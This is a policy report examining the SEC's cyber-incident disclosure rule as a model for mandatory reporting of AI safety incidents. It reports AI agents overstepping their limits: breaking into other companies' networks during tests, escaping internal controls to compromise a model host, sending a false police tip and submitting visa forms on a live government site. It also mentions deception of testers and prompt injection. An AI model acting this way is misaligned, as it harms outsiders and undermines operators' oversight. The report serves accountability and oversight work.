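# Mandatory disclosure of material incidents as a model for reporting AI safety failures

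## The securities rule on cyber incidents and the gap in AI reporting

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The United States has no general duty of this kind for AI safety incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside the limits its operator set, in development, testing or use. Lawmakers who want to create one can study the cyber rule as a precedent, with almost three years of experience to draw on. The rule deals with technical failures that outsiders rarely see, and it leaves the first judgment of their seriousness to the company, which has an obvious interest in keeping quiet.

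### Why companies must disclose at all

Congress created the SEC in 1934, during the Depression that followed the 1929 stock market crash. The SEC traces the laws behind it to the common-sense notion that a company selling securities to the public has to tell the truth about its business. Managers know whether sales have collapsed or a regulator is about to sue, and disclosure gives some of that information to investors, who cannot read the company's internal memos. The SEC makes the company publish the facts but leaves investors to judge whether its shares are worth buying.

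A registrant is a company that must file regular public reports with the SEC. Many companies are not registrants. The SEC explains that the law exempts private offerings to a limited number of people or institutions from registration. A startup can therefore raise money for years without taking on the reporting duties of a listed company.

Companies registered with the SEC file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. They announce major events sooner on Form 8-K, the "current report", generally within four business days, according to the SEC's *Form 8-K*. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives bankruptcy and worrying news about a company's auditor as examples. The form has numbered items for different kinds of events, and until 2023 none of them dealt with cyberattacks.

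### From guidance to a rule

For about a decade, the SEC encouraged companies to make cyber disclosures but had no dedicated rule requiring them. In 2011 its Division of Corporation Finance, the staff who review company filings, told companies that no disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cyber incidents, but that several general ones could still oblige them to report such incidents. For instance, a company that described its main risks or pending lawsuits might mislead investors if it left out a major breach. In 2018 the commissioners who head the agency restated and extended this advice, and also suggested that companies consider stopping insiders from trading between an incident and its disclosure.

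Disclosure practices remained uneven before the SEC adopted its rule. According to the adopting release (SEC, 2023), staff found in company filings that some registrants reported material incidents, most often in the annual report, which can appear many months after the event. Registrants differed in how much they told investors about an incident's cause, scope and impact. Some companies placed their cyber risks among unrelated matters, where investors had trouble finding them.

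The Commission proposed a dedicated rule on 9 March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. Supporters, including the California public employees' pension fund, considered existing disclosure inadequate. The advocacy group Better Markets expected that faster disclosure would leave insiders less time to trade on what they knew. Many companies and trade associations objected that a company filing in the middle of an attack would tip off the attacker and might draw other attackers to the same weakness. The Consumer Technology Association worried that companies might stop sharing warnings with one another, for fear that someone would later use those warnings to question their disclosure decisions.

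The Commission made some concessions. It reduced the detail that companies have to disclose and dropped a plan to make them assess whether small incidents were material in combination. It also added the delay exception, which lets the US Attorney General postpone a disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two on 26 July 2023 (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). The duty to file incident reports began on 18 December 2023, or 180 days later for smaller companies.

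Under Item 1.05, the new part of Form 8-K, a registrant that suffers a cybersecurity incident must judge whether it is material. If it is, the registrant has four business days from that judgment, rather than from the discovery of the incident, to file a Form 8-K. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its actual or likely impact. If some of this information is missing, the registrant files an amendment later.

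A companion provision is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what company filings must contain outside the financial statements. It requires registrants to describe each year how they assess and manage material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks and what part management plays. Investors therefore read about a company's precautions every year, but about a failure of those precautions only when the company judges the failure material.

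### The SEC's reasons and the two dissents

The SEC justified the rule by citing three trends: more of the economy depended on computer systems, attacks had become more common, and the costs to victims were rising, from lost revenue and ransom payments to lawsuits. Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire. He said that either may matter to investors, and that investors should hear about both in a consistent way, in remarks reproduced by the law firm Cooley (2023).

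Direct evidence that companies were hiding incidents was weaker. The SEC wrote only that companies "may be underreporting", and cited a white paper by Bitdefender, a firm that sells security software. This weakness in the argument is hard to avoid because nobody can easily count the incidents that companies keep to themselves, and a regulator of AI incidents would face the same problem.

The Commission also had to explain why a confidential reporting scheme was not enough. In March 2022 Congress had passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors, such as energy and health care, to report cyber incidents to a federal security agency within 72 hours, once that agency had written the detailed rules. The government may publish those reports only in anonymised form, so the law did not serve the SEC's purpose of giving investors information they could act on.

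Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the rule. Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, argued that the SEC could already punish companies that concealed breaches, and cited its 2018 case against Altaba, the former Yahoo. She mainly feared that the filings would help criminals. An attacker who reads a Form 8-K learns when the company noticed the intrusion, how much it knows and how large the financial damage is likely to be, and can set a ransom accordingly. Each amendment updates that information. Investors might also overreact to vague early reports, and nervous companies might file about incidents that were not material.

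Peirce also attacked the SEC's account of the costs. One commenter had estimated them at up to $523 million initially and $308 million a year afterwards. The SEC called this a significant overstatement but conceded that it generally lacked the data to quantify the costs itself. It estimated professional fees at $16 million a year. Neither figure is a good estimate of the final rule's full cost, because the commenter assessed the broader proposal and the SEC's figure covers only those fees.

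Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Final Rule*, asked why cybersecurity should have disclosure rules that no other business risk has. He argued that competitors, supply chains and the loss of customers probably affect a company's share price more, and that the SEC had given no reason for ranking cyber risk above them. He also objected to making companies forecast the effects of an incident within days, which Form 8-K does not require even for a large acquisition. He doubted that investors would want news that endangered national security. Most of them hold shares in many companies, and early, half-correct news of a flaw in widely used software could alarm investors across the whole market.

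These objections apply unevenly to AI. Peirce's point about attackers applies fully when a report would show outsiders how to defeat a safeguard still in use. It is much weaker when a developer reports that a model deceived its testers, since there is usually no intruder waiting to learn what the company knows. Uyeda's complaint is a good one against a rule meant only to inform investors. But a duty to report AI incidents would be meant to protect people who may own no shares in the company, which gives lawmakers a reason to single out AI that the SEC did not have for singling out cyber risk.

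The dispute continued after the vote. In January 2026, SEC Chair Paul Atkins invited the public to say how the agency could stop compelling companies to disclose immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Financial trade associations responded by asking the SEC to repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05, according to the *Final Joint Financial Trades Reg S-K Cyber Comment Letter* (2026) from ICBA, which represents community banks. They were still seeking repeal in June, and Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, noted that they also wanted Congress to keep a law on the confidential sharing of threat information. They seem to object more to making incidents public than to sharing information.

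### What US law leaves out for AI

Item 1.05 already covers a few AI failures. If an AI agent breaks into a registrant's network and the registrant judges the damage material, the registrant must file, just as it would after a human intrusion. But the agent's developer has no duty under Item 1.05 unless it is also a registrant and has suffered a material cyber incident of its own.

Other laws have similar limits. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer published in September, reviews the laws that might apply. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add duties for health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers in its products or makes false claims about its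 safeguards. Federal prosecutors can use fraud and computer crime statutes if a developer recklessly allowed an AI system to commit what would be a crime.

Nearly all of these laws depend on a consequence outside the laboratory, such as a leak of personal data or a deceived customer. Testers may catch a model lying to them or trying to escape their supervision before this has any such consequence. Merken and Scarcella concluded that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or special rule for its industry. California has required the largest developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but there is no general federal duty to report.

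Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care on developers and let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence of their precautions. That proposal is closer to Item 106 than to Item 1.05, because it concerns what a company does to prevent incidents and would not by itself reveal that one had happened.

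### Incidents and near-misses

A reporting duty might cover several kinds of AI safety incident. Some do harm in ordinary use, such as when a system exposes private records or gives dangerous advice that someone follows. In others, a system crosses the limits its operator set and affects outsiders. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that rogue agents had bypassed its internal controls, got onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. Others stay inside the developer's systems, such as when a model deceives its testers or works around a restriction, and staff notice before anyone outside is affected.

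An event can begin in one of these settings and end in another. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. A law that covered only products on the market could miss such a case, and a law that required reporting only after harm occurred would delay the report.

A near-miss is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have led to an incident. The two are easy to confuse because an incident need not cause harm either. If a developer tells an agent to stay inside a closed test environment and the agent finds a way onto the internet, that is an incident even if the agent only looks around, because it crossed a limit. It would be a near-miss if engineers found that the environment had an open internet connection all week but the agent never used it, since the agent broke no rule but could easily have escaped.

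Investors would seldom care about an open connection that nothing used, and a company applying the SEC's test would rarely have to mention it. For safety the same event can be worth a great deal, since another developer may have left the same connection open. Whether to collect near-misses is therefore a choice that the cyber rule cannot settle for AI, and anyone drafting a reporting duty has several such choices to make:

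- The drafters must name who reports and who receives the report, including whether the recipient publishes it or keeps it confidential.
- They must define the event, and decide whether behaviour in testing and near-misses count.
- They must set a threshold of seriousness, and choose whether to measure it by the interests of investors or by the danger to the public.
- They must fix a deadline and its starting point, which can be the moment the company learns of the event (a discovery trigger) or the moment it decides that the event meets the threshold (a determination trigger).
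- They must settle what a company may leave out of its report, and who can postpone disclosure and for how long.
- They must give companies a reason to report when silence looks cheaper, because often the company alone knows that anything went wrong.

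## Choosing who must report and who receives the report

The SEC's cyber rule is meant to inform investors, though anyone can read the filings. Lawmakers writing a duty to report AI safety incidents could require companies to report to a regulator that keeps the reports confidential, or to notify the people and organisations affected. They also have to decide which companies the duty covers. The securities rule is a poor guide to that decision because the developer of a dangerous model may not be an SEC registrant.

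### What each recipient can do with a report

Investors who learn of an incident can sell their shares, vote against the directors or sue over misleading statements. Customers, journalists and rival developers can also use a public filing, and publicity alone sometimes changes behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. US mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to report safety records to investors, and AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after outside auditors published them. In both cases, outsiders could compare companies on the same measure. This is harder with one-off accounts of unusual events, so public incident reports may achieve less than these cases suggest.

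Attackers also read published filings, as Peirce objected, and so do lawyers preparing a claim. A company that expects such readers will write as little as the rule allows.

A regulator that keeps reports confidential can ask for much more than one that publishes them, including the agent's logs, the instructions it received and the safeguard that failed. It can compare reports from competitors who would not share such material with each other, and warn all of them about a shared weakness. But outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator acted on a report.

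The people and organisations affected by an incident usually need to know about it soonest. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. The department needed this news more than any investor did because it had a false lead in its files.

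Telling the affected party is easy when there is only one and the developer knows who it is, but much harder when a chatbot has given bad advice to thousands of anonymous users. Each affected party also sees only its own part of the problem. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice copy of the form failed to load. The police and the State Department each had some odd submissions to deal with, but only someone who knew of both episodes could see that models under test were reaching live government sites.

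### An AI item on Form 8-K

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the US Social Science Research Council, is the fullest proposal for using the securities system. It proposes a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K and a standing section in the annual report on a company's AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. These correspond to Item 1.05 and Item 106 in the cyber rule, respectively. The SEC would also issue guidance on what is material and take action against "AI-washing", meaning misleading claims about a company's AI. The paper also urges Congress to reverse its 2012 changes that let large companies avoid registration.

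The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), a post from the same project, describes a new item under which a company would file when an AI incident had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. The post's examples are a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A change to a model would not require a filing unless it had such an effect. The post also suggests that companies consider whether they must file when figures they already monitor, such as the rate of harmful outputs, change unusually.

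The project collected AI-related Form 8-K filings to show that current disclosure is inadequate. It found 7,856 filings from 1,741 companies between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters such as licensing deals, contracts for computing power and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies mostly used Item 8.01, the voluntary item for other events, to report AI's effects on their business. The project took this to mean that they were unsure where such news belonged or when it was important enough to require a filing. The largest technology companies made less than 1% of the filings: Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

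This evidence has two limits. The researchers published these counts before analysing the full text of the filings, so their remark about safety is provisional. The filings also omit any incidents that companies kept to themselves, so nobody can use them to calculate what share went unreported. Companies may have hidden incidents, or they may have had none that would matter to investors. The second explanation is easy to believe for companies as large as Amazon or Alphabet.

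Allmendinger and colleagues get closer to an answer because they start from the incidents. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and identified 1,901 in which a registrant had built or used the system and had filed reports both before and after the incident. They checked whether those filings mentioned the type of risk involved. In half of the cases, the company mentioned it neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, 27 of them in current reports such as Form 8-K.

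Disclosure has improved since then. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although harms to society were still almost never disclosed. The test was lenient, because a general warning about a type of risk counted as disclosure even if it did not describe what had happened. The databases also depend on press coverage, so they omit incidents that no journalist heard about, where a reporting duty is most needed.

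A dedicated item on Form 8-K would end the confusion about where to file. It would do little about harms to society, because companies would still judge an event by whether it mattered to their own investors. They probably wouldn't report an agent that escaped its test environment without costing anyone money, either.

The SEC may not go even that far. Its Investor Advisory Committee recommended fitting AI into the existing items of Regulation S-K instead of writing a separate AI chapter, according to *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, an article in WJLTA, a University of Washington law journal. That approach avoids a full rulemaking and, with Atkins looking for disclosures to cut, seems more likely than a separate chapter. But it would leave Form 8-K with no specific item for AI incidents.

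### Private developers and what a listing changes

Neither approach reaches a company that has not registered. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* explains how a company can grow that large without registering. The original rule required companies to register once they had 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets. In 2012 the JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, wealthy or professional ones), with $10 million in assets. It also left most employee shareholdings out of the count. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) points out that AI developers have financed their growth almost entirely through venture capital and private share sales. They therefore had no public disclosure duties while they grew.

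Strauss and O'Reilly proposed remedies in Tech Policy Press in October 2025. Regulators would count the investors behind investment vehicles that pool money from many people, narrow the exemption for employee shareholders, and cap the amount a company may raise privately before its reporting duties begin.

Private companies account for many of the known incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no registrant. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the companies named most often.

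Anthropic has since become a registrant. It filed its registration statement, Form S-1, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic now has the same reporting duties as any other registrant, including those under Item 106 and Item 1.05.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic already warns about AI agents in its registration statement. The company considers it unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, and warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace and that insurance may not cover some liabilities. Companies seldom revise such warnings about possible events in much detail after one occurs. Of 845 incidents whose risk type appeared in filings both before and after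 the event, Allmendinger and colleagues found only 23 that led the company to revise the passage to name the technology, product or harm involved.

Being publicly listed would probably not have required Anthropic to disclose the false police tip or the visa applications. Neither was a cyberattack on its own systems, and neither seems large enough to matter to investors in a company that Franzen says had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic disclosed both anyway, before it was a registrant.

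OpenAI is still private, though it filed confidentially for a share offering on 8 June 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic*, The Straits Times, 2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune, it said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff it would list in 2027 or sooner. A duty that depended on listing would therefore cover only one of these two developers today, and OpenAI could delay the duty by delaying its offering.

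### Coverage and recipients in the AI laws

California legislators avoided this problem by basing coverage on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, whether or not they sell shares to the public. It requires them to report incidents, publish risk assessments and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the kind of developer that lawmakers had in mind.

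New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

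| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 training operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027; public records law does not reach the reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 training operations | A new state office for digital governance | No access to reports; the state's leaders get an anonymised annual report from 2028 |
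| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | National market surveillance authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Registrants with a material cyber incident | Investors and the public | The whole filing |

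Illinois is the third state to enact an AI law with incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three states' laws share the same scope, definitions and core obligations, and together bring US regulation surprisingly close to the EU AI Act.

The EU act has two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The act set August 2026 as the start for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 for many systems. The other duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers began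 a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet this duty, including what to tell the AI Office about a serious incident.

A test based on computing power identifies the company that trained the model, but the business using the model or a customer who saw something go wrong may have some of the information about an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concludes that AI may need reports from several kinds of people. It describes a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to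 another 7%.

California and New York partly do this by letting members of the public report incidents. Neither law puts a duty on a business that only runs an agent on another company's model. Such businesses also disclose less in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 58% of incidents in which they supplied the AI system, but for only 24% of those in which they used someone else's. For now, the training threshold is practical because a state office can deal with a short list of companies, and those companies have the logs. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of covered companies as an open question and say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

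### Federal demands and pending bills

The federal government has started to ask for reports too. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out how developers should notify the government. A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their document creates channels for developers to report control incidents and near-misses to the agencies. A control incident is one in which an agent's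 significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls.

The task force said "must", but the agencies' practices are voluntary, and no general federal statute backs the demand. A developer that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure rather than a legal penalty. The demand also doesn't specify whether the public would see the reports.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed writing the duty into federal law. Their Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, builds on the state laws (Goodwin, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would turn the states' approach into a single federal framework and override other state law. They also introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, that bill would require certain large developers to have risk-management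 frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) argues that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A federal standard would probably be modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If Congress overrides the state laws, it will have to name a federal recipient for the reports in place of the state offices and decide whether the reports should stay as private as they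 are now.

### Confidential reports and public summaries

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies in critical sectors report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The reports are confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. Regulators generally may not use a report to take action against the company that sent it, and nobody may use it as evidence in court. The protection covers only the report, so an investigator who learns the same facts another way can still use them.

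Such protection matters even more for AI. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. That information could help other developers prevent the next incident, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. If the company had to publish the report within days, its lawyers would remove most of the useful parts.

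Wei and Heim describe a more general conflict between helping people learn from failures and holding companies responsible for them. A reporting system rarely does both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them for the mistakes they report. Wei and Heim suggest that lawmakers who want both may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

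Confidentiality limits what the public can learn from incident reports, and it does so more for AI than under the cyber law. When CISA proposed its detailed rules in 2024, it expected them to cover more than 300,000 organisations, so an anonymised account of an attack on a water utility could concern any of thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an account of agents breaking into a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI. California and New York therefore have to write summaries that are either too vague to teach readers much or specific enough to reveal the company.

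It would be better to name the developer publicly in serious incidents and protect the details. The developer would send the regulator a full report in confidence, with protections like those in CIRCIA, and would immediately tell any affected party it could identify. Once publication would no longer help an attacker, the regulator would name the developer in a short public summary and explain what its system did, who was affected and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The logs and the technical details of the failed safeguard would stay confidential. The summaries would let the public see whether the regulator was doing its job, which an annual table of totals would not.

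A summary that names the company would bring back some of the fear of lawsuits, since a plaintiff who reads it knows whom to sue. But an incident that harmed outsiders often becomes public anyway, and the plaintiff would still have to prove the case without the confidential report. The fear of lawsuits is a much stronger objection for near-misses and for incidents that never left the developer's own systems, because outsiders may never find out about them and a company has little to lose by staying silent. Reports of those events could remain confidential, with only the technical lessons passed on to other developers.

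The regulator should write the summary itself. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when companies change their risk disclosures after an incident, they mostly do so in general terms. A developer summarising its own failure would have the same reasons to be vague.

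## Defining the event that has to be reported

A company has to recognise an event as potentially reportable before anyone can judge how serious it is. Under the SEC's cyber rule, a registrant first identifies the events that meet the definition of a cybersecurity incident, then assesses which of those are material and must be disclosed. If an event falls outside the definition, the people who would weigh its consequences may never hear of it.

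A definition also affects what a company looks for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts containing a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It began by filtering them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A developer with a legal duty to report models that deceive their testers would have to search the same records for different evidence.

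### The SEC definition, phrase by phrase

Under the SEC definition, a cybersecurity incident is an "unauthorized occurrence", or a "series of related" ones, on or "conducted through" a registrant's information systems. It must jeopardize the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. This means secrets might get out, someone might improperly alter data or software, or the systems might not work when people need them.

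In reply to a commenter, the SEC said that accidents generally count as "unauthorized" occurrences, even with no attacker involved. A company that exposes customer data by mistake has therefore had an incident and must assess whether it is material. This suits AI well, because an agent that deletes a database it had no permission to touch has caused an unauthorized occurrence, whatever led it to do so. An agent that is allowed to delete files but deletes the wrong ones is a harder case, though the SEC's reply suggests that this would count too.

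The SEC added the words about a series when it adopted the final rule. They cover related events that are material together even if each would be too small to disclose alone. AI failures can easily take this form, because a developer runs the same model many times and a fault that does little damage in one run may recur in thousands.

Many commenters objected to "jeopardizes" and wanted the definition to cover only actual harm. The SEC kept the word, mainly because the definition does not by itself require anyone to file. A company discloses only material incidents, and those usually involve actual harm. The SEC also wanted to cover material incidents that have not yet caused harm. When a company's intellectual property is stolen, for example, the damage may come later, when the thieves sell it, but the company can foresee that damage and immediately judge the theft material.

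The definition covers any information systems the registrant owns or uses, including a cloud provider's, because otherwise a registrant could escape the rule by contracting out all its computing. A listed hospital company that lets another firm's AI model handle patient records would therefore have to assess a leak from that firm's servers.

The definition covers only danger to the registrant's own systems or information, which is its main failing for AI. Suppose a developer tests a model on its own computers and the model breaks into another company's network. The attack was "conducted through" the developer's systems, but it put the other company's at risk. If the victim is a registrant, it must assess the intrusion, but the developer need not, even if only the developer knows about it. The definition also leaves out a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a model that helps someone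 design a weapon, because nothing is wrong with the developer's computers in either case.

### The banking associations' narrower version

Financial trade groups still want the kind of wording that the SEC rejected in 2023. The American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, SIFMA, Independent Community Bankers of America and Institute of International Bankers proposed it in their *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) as a fallback if the SEC did not repeal the cyber disclosure rules. They argue that "jeopardizes" covers events that may never cause a loss and pushes companies to speculate about what might happen.

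The groups would also delete the phrase about a series of events, because the rule does not explain what makes events related. The events might share an attacker or only a method, and they might be a year or more apart. A company with recurring minor intrusions cannot tell whether to assess them separately or together. The groups would also limit "information systems" to those within the registrant's control.

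Their preferred model is a notification rule that regulators wrote for banks. Under that rule, an event is a computer-security incident only if it does "actual harm" to a system or the information in it, whether by exposing secrets, corrupting data or interrupting service. Banks must report an incident only if it has also materially disrupted or degraded certain important operations, or is reasonably likely to. These include services to a material portion of the bank's customers, as well as operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States. The words "reasonably likely" mean that banks still have to make some predictions.

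The complaint about "jeopardizes" is a rather weak criticism of Item 1.05, because companies file only about material incidents. It matters more for AI, because the SEC's defence of the word relies on the materiality test to screen out trivial events. An AI law that borrowed the word without such a test would bring in a very large number of reports.

Copying the bank rule would be worse, though. A thief who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would immediately harm their confidentiality, but the developer might not have to report the theft because its services would continue. An agent that escaped a test environment and only looked around would not count either.

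The complaint about "series" is fair, and drafters can address it by defining how the events must be related. For AI, the best criterion is probably a common cause. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and in all four a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. A developer could cover them in one report, however far apart they were, because they had the same cause and needed the same repair.

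### Definitions written for AI

California's SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
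- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and that category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The definition makes no other exception for testing, and none for models used only by the developer's staff. It has no general category for near-misses. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that New York's law shares these definitions.

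The EU AI Act requires actual harm, so near-misses do not count, but harm to one person can be enough. A malfunction is a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count, which could include discrimination by a hiring system. The act generally does not apply to testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and it is less clear whether it applies to purely internal use.

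*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance published in October by three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an incident by the agent's behaviour instead of the resulting harm. Its term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for advanced AI. Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The actions may happen during development, evaluation or use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

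The agencies explain that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone, may cause only a control incident.

They also exclude actions that an attacker directed. In a prompt injection attack, for example, text hidden in a web page might tell an agent to send out confidential files. The agencies treat an agent that obeys as having followed instructions, so they do not regard its action as the primary cause of a control incident. The victim may still have had a cybersecurity incident.

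### The visa applications

The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted in 2026 are a useful test of these definitions because the event was plainly a failure but did very little damage. Hoefer writes that the model was supposed to use a practice copy of the form but went to the live State Department site when the copy failed to load. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a department official's account that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were never compromised.

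Anthropic and the White House task force described the episode very differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations affected. It lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The task force's statement, reproduced by Curi and colleagues, referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

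The submissions were probably unauthorised under the SEC's definition, which includes accidents, but they did not endanger Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic would have had nothing to assess even if it had already been a registrant. The result is the same under the bank rule. The California and New York definition does not apply either, because nobody was hurt and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was deceiving its developer. In the EU, 20 applications that nobody processed would not count as any of the listed harms.

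The control incident definition fits much better. Nobody had told the model to use the live site, and giving it a practice form at least implicitly limited its task. The agencies give unauthorised interactions with external parties as an example of a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like one.

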